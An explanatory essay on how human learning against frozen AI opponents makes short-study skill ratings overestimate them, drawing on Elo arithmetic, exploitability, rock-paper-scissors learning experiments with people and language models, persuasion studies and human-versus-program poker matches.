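# How human learning undermines AI skill ratings from short studies

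## What a rating from a short study measures, and how a fixed opponent can be learned

A skill rating is a number that sums up how well a player does against other players. Chess federations have rated people this way for decades, and AI researchers now use the same arithmetic to rate programs in board games, in poker, and in conversation, where people choose the argument or advice they prefer. When the opponents are people, the study is often short. Each volunteer faces the AI system for one session or a handful of games, and researchers combine the results into a single rating. Few of the volunteers have encountered the system before.

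Developers freeze many AI systems after training, so the systems stop learning while the people who face them continue to learn. Such a system is a fixed opponent. Its individual moves may be random, but its way of playing or arguing stays the same between sessions. A rating from first meetings can describe those meetings accurately and still be too high as a forecast of how the system will do against people who have had time to learn how it plays or argues. The size of the overestimate varies widely, and sometimes people practise for a long time without finding anything they can use.

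### How results become a rating

The best-known scale is the Elo scale, after Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master who designed it for chess. Every player has a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the score between the two players. If A has the rating Ra and B has the rating Rb, A's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

with a win worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5, a lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 200 gives 0.76. A researcher usually has the score and wants the gap, so the formula has to run backwards. A player who scores p has a lead, in points, of

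400 log10(p/(1 − p))

Suppose a program plays one game each against 50 people, all rated 1500, and wins 30. Then p is 0.6, p/(1 − p) is 1.5, and the lead is about 70 points, so the program gets a rating of about 1570.

The same curve works for many players, though the calculation is larger. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rank language models that play ten games on Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle. They give each model a strength γ and assume that model i beats model j with probability γi/(γi + γj), which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. They then find the strengths that best fit all the results and convert them to ratings with R = 400 log10 γ. An older method updates the ratings after each game, moving a player's rating by K(S − E), where S is the actual score and K is a constant. *HAL* (2026), a study of training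 language models to seem more human, uses this method with K = 32 and starts everyone at 1500. These ratings depend slightly on the order of the games, so *HAL* averages over 500 random shuffles.

Shuffling the order of the results does no harm when comparing language models that don't change, but with human opponents it erases any sign of learning that the original order would show.

Plomecka and colleagues note that online game sites such as Lichess use rating systems that let a person's skill change over time. Their own models are saved versions with fixed weights, so one strength per model is enough. When a fixed program plays people over several sessions, the program stays the same but the people change. A researcher who gives each person a single constant rating is therefore applying an assumption that was true for matches between fixed models but isn't true for people who are learning.

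Rating skill in conversation takes an extra step, because no rule decides who won. One option is to use a judge. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and language models in emotional-support dialogue, collects preferences between pairs of responses and fits Elo-style ratings to them. The other option is to measure how the conversation changed the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare AI systems with human persuaders. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader's score is the shift in agreement, measured against people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. AI systems beat randomly recruited laypeople by 8.2 points.

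Across Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations, and many took part in several sessions. The researchers report that the AI's lead also held in people's first session, so it does not depend on repeat participants. The result looks solid as a first-session rating, but it does not measure how someone responds to their twentieth conversation with the same system.

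All of these figures are relative to the players in the study. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes this point about language models that play Mafia, the party game of secret killers. Ratings from games among models rank the models against each other but don't show how they compare with people. A change in the pool can also change a player's rating when nobody's play has changed. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent's Elo rating rises if someone adds many copies of an opponent that it beats. The pool also changes as the opponents practice, so for rating purposes the same 50 people can be a different pool in June than they were in March.

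A study in which each person plays the system once cannot detect this learning, because it has no later result to compare with the first. A study with repeated games can also miss it if the analysis pools them. In the human evaluation for *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023), 20 people each played ten games in a row with six copies of one agent. They played Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, and spent five games on each side. The human figures are win rates averaged over the 100 games on that side. An average of 40 per cent, for example, could come from people who won 40 per cent of the time throughout or from people who began at 20 per cent and finished at 60, so it does not show how well the agent would hold up against repeated play after release.

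### What it means to learn a fixed opponent

When two players both adapt, the best strategy for each keeps changing. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who discovers that paper works will soon face an opponent who has switched to scissors. If one player stops adapting, the problem becomes much simpler, because that player is now a fixed part of the environment, like a die with an unknown bias. The other player only has to find out which actions work best.

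*Adversarial Policies* (2019), a study of attacks on game-playing agents, states this formally. If the victim follows a fixed strategy, even one that involves chance, the two-player game reduces to a single-player decision problem. The victim's choices become part of the rules that determine how one situation leads to the next. Because the victim is a black box, the attacker does not know those rules and has to learn by acting and watching what follows. *Adversarial Policies* treats a fixed victim as the common case, since developers train a model and then deploy it with static weights. A person playing against a frozen program is in the attacker's position, but can play far fewer games.

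A system can react to its opponent and still be fixed in this sense. A chatbot adapts its replies to what a person types, but if the same conversation would produce the same distribution of replies next week, the person has a stable pattern to learn.

The most that anyone could gain from such learning is the score of a best response, meaning the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent whose strategy does not move. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the definitions for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Write v(π, σ) for the average result of a player who uses strategy π against an opponent who uses σ. The best response to π is the σ that makes v(π, σ) as small as possible. The value of the game, v*, is the average result that a player can guarantee with perfect play:

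v* = max over π of (min over σ of v(π, σ))

The exploitability of π is how far it falls short of that guarantee when the opponent plays the best response:

exploitability of π = v* − (min over σ of v(π, σ))

An exploitability of zero means that no opponent, however well prepared, can do better than the game itself allows. (For a pair of strategies, Timbers and colleagues take the average of the two players' shortfalls.)

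Rock-paper-scissors is a small example of all this. A program might play rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 30 per cent and scissors 30 per cent, choosing independently each round. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0.

| The opponent plays | Opponent wins | Tie | Opponent loses | Opponent's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each move at random, one time in three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
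| always rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
| always paper | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.10 |
| always scissors | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.10 |

The program breaks even against a random opponent but loses 0.10 points a round to someone who always plays paper. No other strategy does better against the program, so always playing paper is the best response. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, because a perfectly random player can guarantee a break-even result and nobody can guarantee more. The program's exploitability is therefore 0.10.

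In Elo terms, with a tie as half a win, the program scores 0.50 per round against the random player and 0.45 against the paper player, a difference of about 35 points. But a rating study may well count a whole match as one result, and over a match of 100 rounds the paper player scores roughly 0.88, a gap of about 350 points. The program plays the same way against both opponents, so its rating depends on whether its opponents have noticed that paper works well against it.

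A player who only kept a tally of the program's moves would need around 200 rounds before a 40 per cent share of rock was two standard errors above one third. A first session of 20 or 30 rounds is unlikely to reveal much, and a study built from such sessions would rate the program as average and find no obvious flaw. Real programs may have larger biases, or biases that depend on the previous move, and those can be easier or harder to spot.

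Even strong opponents often fail to expose a weakness if they don't learn to exploit it. Timbers and colleagues note that in rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random, which is the safest strategy, only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock. They also found that in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, a program close to perfect play won only about 30 per cent of what was available from a weak, highly exploitable agent, though in Liar's Dice such a program won 87 per cent. Because safe play is not necessarily the most profitable play against a particular opponent, a panel of excellent players who haven't adapted to that opponent can leave most of a weakness unexposed.

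An exploit may be little use against other opponents. The person who always plays paper loses every round to anyone who always plays scissors. Such results are non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A, so no single scale can put the three in order. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that Elo gives rock, paper and scissors identical ratings and predicts an even chance for each pairing. They also give an example from Go, with two versions of the program AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. The first version beat the second 70 per cent of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60 per cent of the time. Elo ratings for the field predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Similarly, a person who has learned one program's habits may now beat that program while losing to people whom it beats.

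### Three claims that one number may have to support

A short study is the right way to measure how well a system does against people meeting it for the first time, provided the volunteers resemble the people who will face it later. Such a study suits a chatbot that talks to each customer once, or a game bot that strangers play for a single evening.

The reader may instead want to know how well the system does once opponents have practised. The study then has to state how much they practised, because a person is a different opponent after five hundred games than after five. It also needs a way to separate what people learned about this particular opponent from general improvement at the game, which would help them against anyone.

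In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested their agent, SearchBot, in 116 anonymous games on a website for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, using the version where players cannot talk. SearchBot averaged 26.6 per cent of the points, compared with 14.3 per cent for the average human. Gray and colleagues call performance among human players the most important measure, but they add that it does not capture how those players might adapt. They write that a highly exploitable bot might eventually do poorly even after a good start, so they tested exploitability separately.

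Exploitability measures a third quantity, the program's worst-case performance, and is hard to obtain. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, by the count that Timbers and colleagues cite, and nobody can compute an exact best response. Researchers can instead train a second program, an exploiter, whose only task is to beat the first. Its result is a lower bound on exploitability, since a better exploiter might do better.

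Exploitability is also easy to misread. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because each is certain to lose to the right opponent, yet hardly anyone would call them equally good. They suggest looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit. When they tried this on their own chess program, modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, their exploiter beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against versions with 100,000 or more. They lean towards the explanation that the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from, though those versions may instead have been sound. A failed search for a weakness is therefore weaker evidence of soundness than it looks, and this probably applies to human searchers too.

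### Why more volunteers do not fix it

Every rating has sampling error because it depends on which people took part and how their games happened to go. The program that won 30 games out of 50 has a rating of 1570, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1475 to 1680. With 5,000 first-time players and the same 60 per cent, the interval shrinks to roughly 1560 to 1580. *HEART* gives the standard error as the square root of 1/n on the model's log scale, where n is the number of comparisons. This is about 17 Elo points for 100 comparisons and under 2 for 10,000. SearchBot's 26.6 per cent has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, and halving that error would take about four times as many games.

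A larger sample does not reduce the error from learning. Suppose that those 5,000 people came back for ten more sessions, learned the program's habits, and held it to an even score, while playing no better against anyone else. Against them, the program would now be a 1500 player. The first study's interval excludes that rating, and a study with 50,000 newcomers would exclude it even more firmly. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of performance at first meeting, but only results from people with practice can measure how much performance changes after that. Those results could also show the program doing better, if experience made people easier to beat or to persuade.

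Confidence intervals on leaderboards are easy to misread for this reason. Plomecka and colleagues compute theirs by resampling the matches 500 times, a standard method that gives a good estimate of how much the rating would vary if similar matches were played again. The interval doesn't show how the rating would change once the human players have practiced, because their matches would then differ from the ones sampled.

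### Found by playing, or taught by someone else

A person can find an exploit by playing the same system repeatedly, or be taught one that other people or a machine have already found.

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) draw a similar distinction in *Leveling the Playing Field*, which considers what would make a match between a human and a machine fair. They separate fairness of experience, which is about time spent playing, from fairness of knowledge, which is about access to what others have compiled. Their chess example is the 1997 match between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and IBM's computer Deep Blue. The IBM team had prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from Kasparov, though none of that preparation came up in the match. Kasparov complained that he should have had Deep Blue's earlier games to study. If developers may tune a program to a person, Canaan and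 colleagues ask, shouldn't the person be able to review many of the program's games, get a summary of the strategies it uses most, perhaps even inspect its source code?

For ratings, the two routes differ mainly in who has to discover the opponent's weaknesses. Someone who learns by playing has to put in the hours, so a rating after ten hours of practice is a reasonable guide to results against other people with ten hours. A taught exploit needs only one discoverer and then spreads. A newcomer who has read about it online has never played the AI but benefits from someone else's practice, so first-session opponents can no longer be clearly separated from practised ones. A program can also discover the exploit, as when an amateur beat a top Go program with a strategy that another program had found.

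Exploits found by machines do not always work in human play. Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day to train an exploiter against their own AlphaZero-style Go program. It learned to win very reliably by taking advantage of how the game was scored at the end. Most computer Go software does not remove dead stones before scoring. Human players would have removed them and counted the result as a win for the original program.

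Teaching can also fail. Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 elite competitive debaters who had already been less persuasive than the AI, and gave them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how the researchers had prompted it, and look up what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards the AI's lead had fallen from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. This is not quite a case of learning to beat a fixed opponent, because the debaters were competing with the AI to persuade a listener, and the listener is the one who would have to learn its habits. But it suggests that study has limits. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while before coaching the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half, and coaching can't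 teach a debater to write as fast as the AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished.

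## Rock-paper-scissors: how fast people learn a predictable opponent

The made-up program that played rock 40 per cent of the time was hard to catch because its bias was small and a player could find it only by counting. In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul had students play against easier opponents, programs that followed a rule nine times out of ten. Brockbank's doctoral dissertation, *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated Interactions* (2023), describes the same experiment in more detail. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues later gave the same games to language models in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026), so we can compare how quickly people and machines learn a fixed opponent.

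### Seven programs and what it takes to beat them

The players were 218 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, who took part for course credit. Each played 300 rounds in a web browser against one of seven programs. They had ten seconds to pick a move, and then saw both moves and the result. A win earned 3 points, a tie nothing, and a loss cost 1, with running totals on the screen. The students knew they would face the same opponent throughout but nothing else about it. (Wang and colleagues write that the students also knew the strategy was fixed, which is not in Brockbank's account.)

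Each program chose the move set by its rule 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two moves 5 per cent of the time. Someone who knew the rule could therefore win 90 per cent of rounds, compared with a third for someone guessing.

| What the program usually plays | What a player needs to know to predict it | Average human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The move that beats its own last move | Its last move | 59–67% |
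| The move that loses to its own last move | Its last move | 59–67% |
| The move that beats the person's last move | The person's last move | 59–67% |
| A copy of the person's last move | The person's last move | 59–67% |
| After a win, the same move again; after a loss, the move that beats its last; after a tie, the move that loses to its last | Its last move and the result | 41.3% |
| After a win, the move that beats its last; after a loss, the move that loses to its last; after a tie, the same move again | Its last move and the result | 39.7% |
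| A move that depends on the last result and on how it last changed its move | Its last two moves and the last result | 34.1% |

The range in the first four rows covers all four of the simple programs, whose averages ran from 59.1 to 66.5 per cent.

The program in the first row cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order, with occasional slips. It plays each move about a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't help the player predict the next one. The player has to notice the order instead. If the program has just played rock, it will probably play paper next, so the player should choose scissors. The best response is always the move that would have lost to the program's last one, so the player only has to remember that last move.

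The program in the fifth row also looks at who won. Suppose that it has just played rock:

| Result for the program | The person had played | The program's likely next move | The person should play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Scissors | Rock | Paper |
| Loss | Paper | Paper | Scissors |
| Tie | Rock | Scissors | Rock |

The same pattern holds after paper or scissors, with the moves shifted accordingly. After rock, the trick that beats the cycling program is to always play scissors, but against this program that is right only when it has just lost. Someone who used the trick in every round would win about a third of the time in the long run, the same as by guessing. To do better, the person has to realize that the result of the previous round matters and learn a different response to each result.

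The last program distinguishes still more situations, nine in all, because its move depends on both the result of the previous round and whether its own previous change was up, down or a repeat. Each situation has its own instruction. If the nine come up about equally often, a player meets each one about 33 times in 300 rounds but only about twice in the first 20.

Rock-paper-scissors is convenient here because there is almost no general skill to learn, so a rise in someone's win rate has to come from something about the particular opponent. But people can win more without understanding the opponent. Brockbank left out a program that plays whatever would lose to the person's last move, because someone who kept playing rock would beat it without noticing the pattern.

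### How the win rates changed over 300 rounds

Brockbank split the game into ten segments of 30 rounds each. People learned quickly against the four simple programs and stayed well above chance for most of the game. Against the two programs that reacted to the result, people did not win noticeably more than a third of rounds until the last 100, and they never did as well as people facing the simple ones. Against the most complex program, they stayed at chance throughout.

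Even the quick learners won far fewer rounds than they could have. A win rate of 59 to 67 per cent over the whole game is what a player would get by guessing for 125 to 165 rounds and then playing perfectly. Few students can have done exactly that. Some probably saw the pattern early but kept making mistakes, and others may never have seen it, but the figure gives a sense of how much an average player loses while learning a very simple rule.

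People had partial success against the fifth and sixth programs, but Brockbank found that in the last 100 rounds they beat these programs reliably only after a tie. After a win or a loss, they did no better than chance. They may have learned one of the three instructions and missed the others. Another possible explanation he gives is that people who fall into a regular habit in their own moves will happen to win more often after ties against these two programs. In either case, a win rate of 41 per cent doesn't mean that people had found the rule.

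It is a little odd that people failed to spot such rules in a program, because they follow similar ones themselves. In earlier experiments that Brockbank reviews, players often repeated a move after a win and switched after a loss.

Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, tried to find out which part of the task is difficult. They built an artificial player around OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The player proposes a theory about its opponent in words, checks it against the next few moves, and keeps it if it predicts well. It succeeded and struggled against mostly the same programs as the students. When told the rule, it won more than 80 per cent of rounds against every program except the most complex. It did nearly as well when given a list of all seven rules to choose from. Letting it consider more theories at once, or making its guesses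 more random, did not help. But a hint to watch whether the opponent's changes depended on the last result raised its win rates against the two result-based programs to 67 and 72 per cent.

If people are like this, they fail because the right idea never occurs to them, and they could see evidence for it for a long time without that changing. A one-sentence tip from another player might then help more than hundreds of rounds. But this finding comes from a model of people, and the model did badly against a program the students beat easily, the one that copies the person's last move. Cross and colleagues say the hints still need to be tested on humans.

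They also compared the theories that the artificial player and the students stated about their opponents. Both sometimes described an opponent as random, or as always doing the same thing, when they had missed its actual pattern. A researcher who relies on exit interviews to find out whether a system has habits could easily get the wrong answer.

### What a shorter study would have found

The students took 691 seconds on average to play 300 rounds, or a little over two seconds a round. At that pace, twenty rounds would have taken less than a minute. The whole learning curve in this experiment fits into a session of under twelve minutes, so "one session" is a poor measure of how much practice someone has had.

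Against the three harder programs, people would have won about a third of the first ten or twenty rounds, so a study that short would have shown no weakness. For two of those programs, a study of 100 rounds would probably have shown much the same. For the most complex one, even 300 rounds were too few to reveal the weakness, although a player who knew the program's rule could have won 90 per cent of the time.

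The results for the four simple programs are less clear-cut, because Brockbank's first segment already covers 30 rounds and some people were learning during it. One player's results over 20 rounds would have shown very little, since someone who guesses wins six or seven rounds on average, and about one guesser in five wins nine or more. Pooling 30 players would reduce the standard error to about two percentage points, which might be enough to show that people had a small edge. It would not have shown how large that edge would become.

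A short study would therefore probably have rated all seven programs as roughly equal. After 300 rounds, however, people were winning about 60 per cent of rounds against some programs and 34 per cent against another. Yet all seven are equally exploitable, because a best response wins 90 per cent of rounds against each.

If each round counts as a game, a newcomer who guesses has the same Elo rating as any of these programs. A player who wins 63 per cent of rounds, and splits the rest evenly between ties and losses, is rated about 165 points higher than the program. Someone who knows the rule is rated about 435 points higher.

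### Language models learned the rules sooner

Wang and colleagues ran the same seven programs against four language models in November and December 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and GPT 5.1 and the smaller, openly available GPT OSS 120B from OpenAI. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each program, under the same scoring system as the students.

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did and reached a near-optimal win rate sooner. People's win rates were similar to theirs by the end, so much of the models' advantage came from the early rounds. These models also did better than people against the two programs that react to the result. Wang and colleagues describe people as near-random against those two programs, which slightly understates their performance, since Brockbank found their win rates of about 40 per cent to be reliably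 above chance. No person or model beat the most complex program. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not use the game record as it grew longer.

To look for possible causes of the difference, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves computer code, to produce short programs that predict each player's choices. The program that fitted people kept a simple count of the opponent's moves. The programs for the Gemini models counted how often each move followed another, and the one for GPT 5.1 looked two moves back. All of them also tracked which of the player's own moves had worked well after each combination of moves. The researchers present these programs as hypotheses that fit the data and don't claim that any of the players actually think this way.

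This suggests that a panel of people may be slow to find a system's weaknesses, and that a machine exploiter could find some of them first. But the contest was uneven, because the language models received a complete written record of the game before every move, while the students had the latest result, the score and their memory. The students also spent only about two seconds on each round, though they could have taken ten just to choose. Cross and colleagues expect that many people would do well even against the hardest program if they were given the rule, tools for keeping track, more time and better reasons to try. Neither study tested students with notebooks, who would probably be a fairer comparison.

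The result also depends on the model. In the experiments by Cross and colleagues, GPT-4o without the added components for testing theories performed at or below chance against six of the seven programs. Wang and colleagues contrast their findings with an earlier study by Fan and others, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. They attribute the difference to progress in the models. That probably explains most of it, but Fan's games lasted only ten rounds, which gave players very little to learn from.

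### Other laboratory results, and what carries over

Brockbank's review cites older experiments, from 2009 and 2013, in which people learned to exploit a computerised opponent that favoured one move, provided that the bias was strong enough. In a 2014 study, people faced several biased opponents in turn and exploited one after another, but how well they did depended on which opponent they had faced before. A volunteer who has just played a different system may therefore perform differently from one who has played none.

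People did not always learn to beat a program within 300 rounds. In a second experiment, 194 students faced eight programs that tracked patterns in the student's moves and played to beat the most likely next one. Students did well against the simplest programs, and 22 out of 26 came out ahead against one of them. Against the most complex program, only 4 out of 26 broke even or better. These programs also followed a set procedure that a player could in principle have exploited. But they were adapting to the student while the student was trying to learn how they played, and the students could not break their more complicated habits.

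It is hard to say how much of this applies to larger systems, because several features of the experiment made learning easier than usual. People had only three moves to choose from and saw the result within seconds, whereas a game of Go can take hours, and people who take advice from a chatbot may never find out whether it was right. Most importantly, Brockbank and Vul built every program to follow a pattern nine times out of ten. A trained system might have no habit that a person can use, or it might have one that shows up only in rare positions. The number of rounds people needed here is therefore not an estimate of how many they would need in poker or Go.

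Other features of the study made learning harder. The students had little at stake, could not compare notes, and stopped after about twelve minutes. Brockbank also points out that it is difficult to predict a move in rock-paper-scissors from what the other player believes or wants, so players can do little except search for sequences. In a richer game, an experienced player can ask why an opponent made one odd move, and may use the answer to find a general weakness much faster than these students did.

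## Poker: a professional against a fixed program over thousands of hands

In rock-paper-scissors, the score soon makes it clear when a player has worked out the opponent's rule, because that player starts winning most rounds. Poker players can make the right decisions for days and still lose because of the cards. In 2003 Gautam Rao, an expert known online as "thecount", played about 7,000 hands against PsOpti1, a program from the University of Alberta. He changed his approach halfway through and finished ahead, and he could explain what he had changed and why. But his winnings alone make it hard to tell whether he had learned to beat the program or was dealt better cards.

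### A large game and a small model of it

The game was two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards then appear face up, three together and then two one at a time. The players bet before the first shared cards and after each new deal. They can fold, match the other player's bet or raise, and "limit" means that the rules fix the size of every bet. Researchers count winnings in small bets, the size used in the first two betting rounds. Because each hand starts with forced bets, a player who folds every time loses 0.75 small bets per hand.

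In *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*, Billings, Burch and colleagues tried to approximate an equilibrium strategy, which has an exploitability of zero in a two-player game like this one. The full game has a size of around 10^18, far too large for them to solve, so they solved models with a size of around 10^7 and used the solutions to play the real game.

Much of the reduction came from sorting hands into six or seven groups. Most groups are based on how likely a hand is to win, and one is for weak hands that could become strong. The models contain only these groups and the chances of moving between them when a new card appears, rather than individual cards. The researchers also cut the maximum number of bets per player in each round from four to three, and used a separate solution for the first betting round. The result is a large table with the probabilities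 of folding, calling and raising in each situation. PsOpti1 looks up the situation that matches its hand and chooses an action at random with those probabilities. The table never changes, so PsOpti1 is a fixed opponent.

An exact solution to the model is guaranteed to be safe only in the model. Billings and colleagues call their strategies "pseudo-optimal" because they are not guaranteed to be accurate, or even reasonable, in real poker. PsOpti1 gives every hand in a group the same probabilities, although the best play may differ between them. It also treats all hands as equally likely when the second round of betting begins, ignoring what the first round suggests about the opponent's cards. In *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, Billings (2006) describes a visible mismatch between the early and later play of these programs. One of them might raise repeatedly before the shared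 cards are dealt, building a large pot, and then fold to a single small bet, which is almost always a mistake.

### Rao's 7,030 hands

More than 100 volunteers played the Alberta programs on a public website. Those who faced PsOpti1 lost an average of 0.057 small bets per hand over 46,479 hands. One experienced player lost a 1,000-hand match and concluded that the program had figured out how he played, though it did not model its opponents. A player the researchers rated as intermediate played 16,288 hands and still finished slightly behind.

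Rao was a much stronger player, the biggest winner in the history of the oldest online game, with a very aggressive style. He played his 7,030 hands over several days. PsOpti1 had some luck at the start, and then Rao won about 0.2 small bets per hand for the next 2,000 hands. After that he lost 300 small bets in fewer than 400 hands, though he believes he played below his best during them. He came back the next day and kept losing. After 3,700 hands he was 200 small bets down, and he stopped to rethink.

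Rao usually kept betting until the other player folded, but PsOpti1 often called to the end with nothing better than a jack or queen high. That would be a bad habit against most people, but it works well against someone who bluffs a lot. Rao became less aggressive and won 600 small bets over the next 1,100 hands, though he attributed some of this to good cards. He also knew the program did not adapt to its opponents, so he could test it methodically without worrying about becoming predictable. His winnings dropped sharply again at around 5,400 hands, but he finished 0.048 small bets per hand ahead, or about 340 in total.

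Billings and colleagues caution that this win was not statistically conclusive. They still thought that a poker master who understood the program's design well could eventually win at least 0.20 small bets per hand. They considered that understanding hard to gain in normal play, because the program mixes its tactics well enough to hide what it is doing. The best evidence for their estimate is Billings himself, a master-level player who won 0.228 small bets per hand over 2,872 hands and later reported a rate of about 0.3 after long experience. But he had helped build the program, so he is more like someone who was taught its weaknesses than someone who found them by playing.

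### Learning or luck?

Billings and colleagues report that the result of a single hand typically varies by plus or minus 6 small bets. If that is the standard deviation, the standard error of a player's average after n hands is 6/√n. After 7,030 hands it is 0.072 small bets per hand, which is larger than Rao's average win of 0.048. His true edge could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.09 to +0.19.

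The same formula gives the number of hands needed to put an edge two standard errors above zero. Showing that a player has *gained* an edge takes four times as many, because it means comparing the first half of the match with the second, and luck affects each half separately.

| Small bets per hand | Hands to show an edge this large | Hands to show an improvement this large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3,600 | 14,400 |
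| 0.10 | 14,400 | 57,600 |
| 0.05 | 57,600 | 230,400 |

These numbers are on the low side, since even with this many hands a real edge would pass the test only about half the time.

Rao lost about 0.05 small bets per hand before his pause and won about 0.16 afterwards. This change of roughly 0.21 is as large as the edge the researchers thought a master could reach, but it is only one and a half standard errors. The timing of the pause also exaggerates the change, because people tend to stop and rethink after a bad run, and on average they will do better afterwards even if they play exactly as before. The gain of 600 small bets in 1,100 hands looks more convincing, at about three standard deviations, but that stretch starts near a low point and somebody picked it out after seeing the whole graph. Over 7,030 hands, a player with no edge would typically have a gap of about 800 small bets between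 the best and worst points of the match.

A match of a few hundred hands would have shown almost nothing about which side was better. After 300 hands, the 95 per cent margin is about plus or minus 0.68 small bets per hand, nearly as much as a player loses by folding every hand. A player with a true edge of 0.20 small bets per hand would still be behind about 28 per cent of the time. The program would probably have won a very short match against Rao because it had a lucky start.

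In his thesis, Billings reanalyzed the match with a method that removes much of the luck. It compares each decision with what a sensible baseline player would have done with the same cards, and credits the player only with the difference. This requires knowing the folded cards, which the Alberta server had recorded. The standard deviation fell from 5.756 small bets per hand to 2.109, and Rao's estimated edge fell from 0.048 to 0.011. By this analysis, PsOpti1 played slightly better early on, Rao's collapse was almost entirely bad luck, and his change of tactics was a good decision even though he kept losing for a while. Billings sees a learning curve in the upward bend of the adjusted results. He also writes that the two were playing roughly on par towards the end, so if Rao was learning, he had improved only a little. The standard error is still 0.025, so an edge of zero remains quite possible.

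The overall figure also combines two large effects that nearly cancel. Rao was losing 0.080 small bets per hand before the first shared cards were dealt, because he folded too often, and winning 0.074 in the next betting round. He had found the program's bluff-calling habit, but he could not see his own costly habit from the running score.

Luck also obscured the progress of Vexbot, an adaptive program from the same group, when it played 300,000 hands against PsOpti4, a later version of the fixed program. By the luck-adjusted figures, Vexbot found a winning approach after about 80,000 hands, but its raw winnings did not show a steady gain until about 130,000. In other runs it found a much better exploit, often within a few thousand hands.

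Another way to reduce the effect of luck is to deal the same cards twice. Two people play separate copies of the program, each person getting the cards that the program gets in the other room. *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, 2016) reports that this lowers the standard deviation from about 5 small bets per hand to 1.8. Alberta's program Polaris played professionals in matches of 500 such deals, narrowly losing the series in 2007 and narrowly winning in 2008. But the margin of error in a 500-deal match was about 0.16 small bets per hand, and a strong professional hopes to win 0.05. Neither result was statistically significant at the time. A later analysis with better corrections for luck found that Polaris had been the favourite in 2007 as well, so the original score probably favoured the weaker side.

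### What a perfectly informed opponent could win

Even if Rao gained little, PsOpti1 may have had many more weaknesses than he found. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, looked at how much an opponent could win from later programs if it knew their strategies exactly. These programs played no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Most grouped hands, as PsOpti1 had, and they also allowed for only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet another amount, the program treated it as the most similar size in its model.

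Lisý and Bowling's test, local best response, is a simple program that can look up how its opponent would play every possible hand. It starts by treating every opponent hand that its own cards don't rule out as equally likely. Whenever the opponent acts, the program raises the probability of the hands that would often lead to that action and lowers the others. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value, assuming nobody bets again after the opponent's immediate response. This is a crude way to play, so its winnings are only a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability.

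Winnings are measured in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 of these units. The table shows the test's winnings against four programs, both when it could only call or fold and in its most successful version.

| Program | Won by calling and folding only | Most won with any set of bets |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
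| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

Allowing for sampling error, every program would lose more than 3,180 units per hand to the opponent best able to exploit it, over four times what it would lose by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the margin in each match among the top three was under 24 units per hand. Slumbot had also beaten Act1, although Act1 did better in the exploitability test. Competition results were therefore a very poor guide to how much a well-informed opponent could win from these programs.

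A practised human could not necessarily win 3,000 units per hand, because no person can look up a program's probabilities for all 1,326 possible hands and recalculate them after every bet. Slumbot's worst case is also worse than that of a program that always folds, but that doesn't make Slumbot the weaker player. The figures show that there was a great deal to learn, but not how much of it a person could learn by playing.

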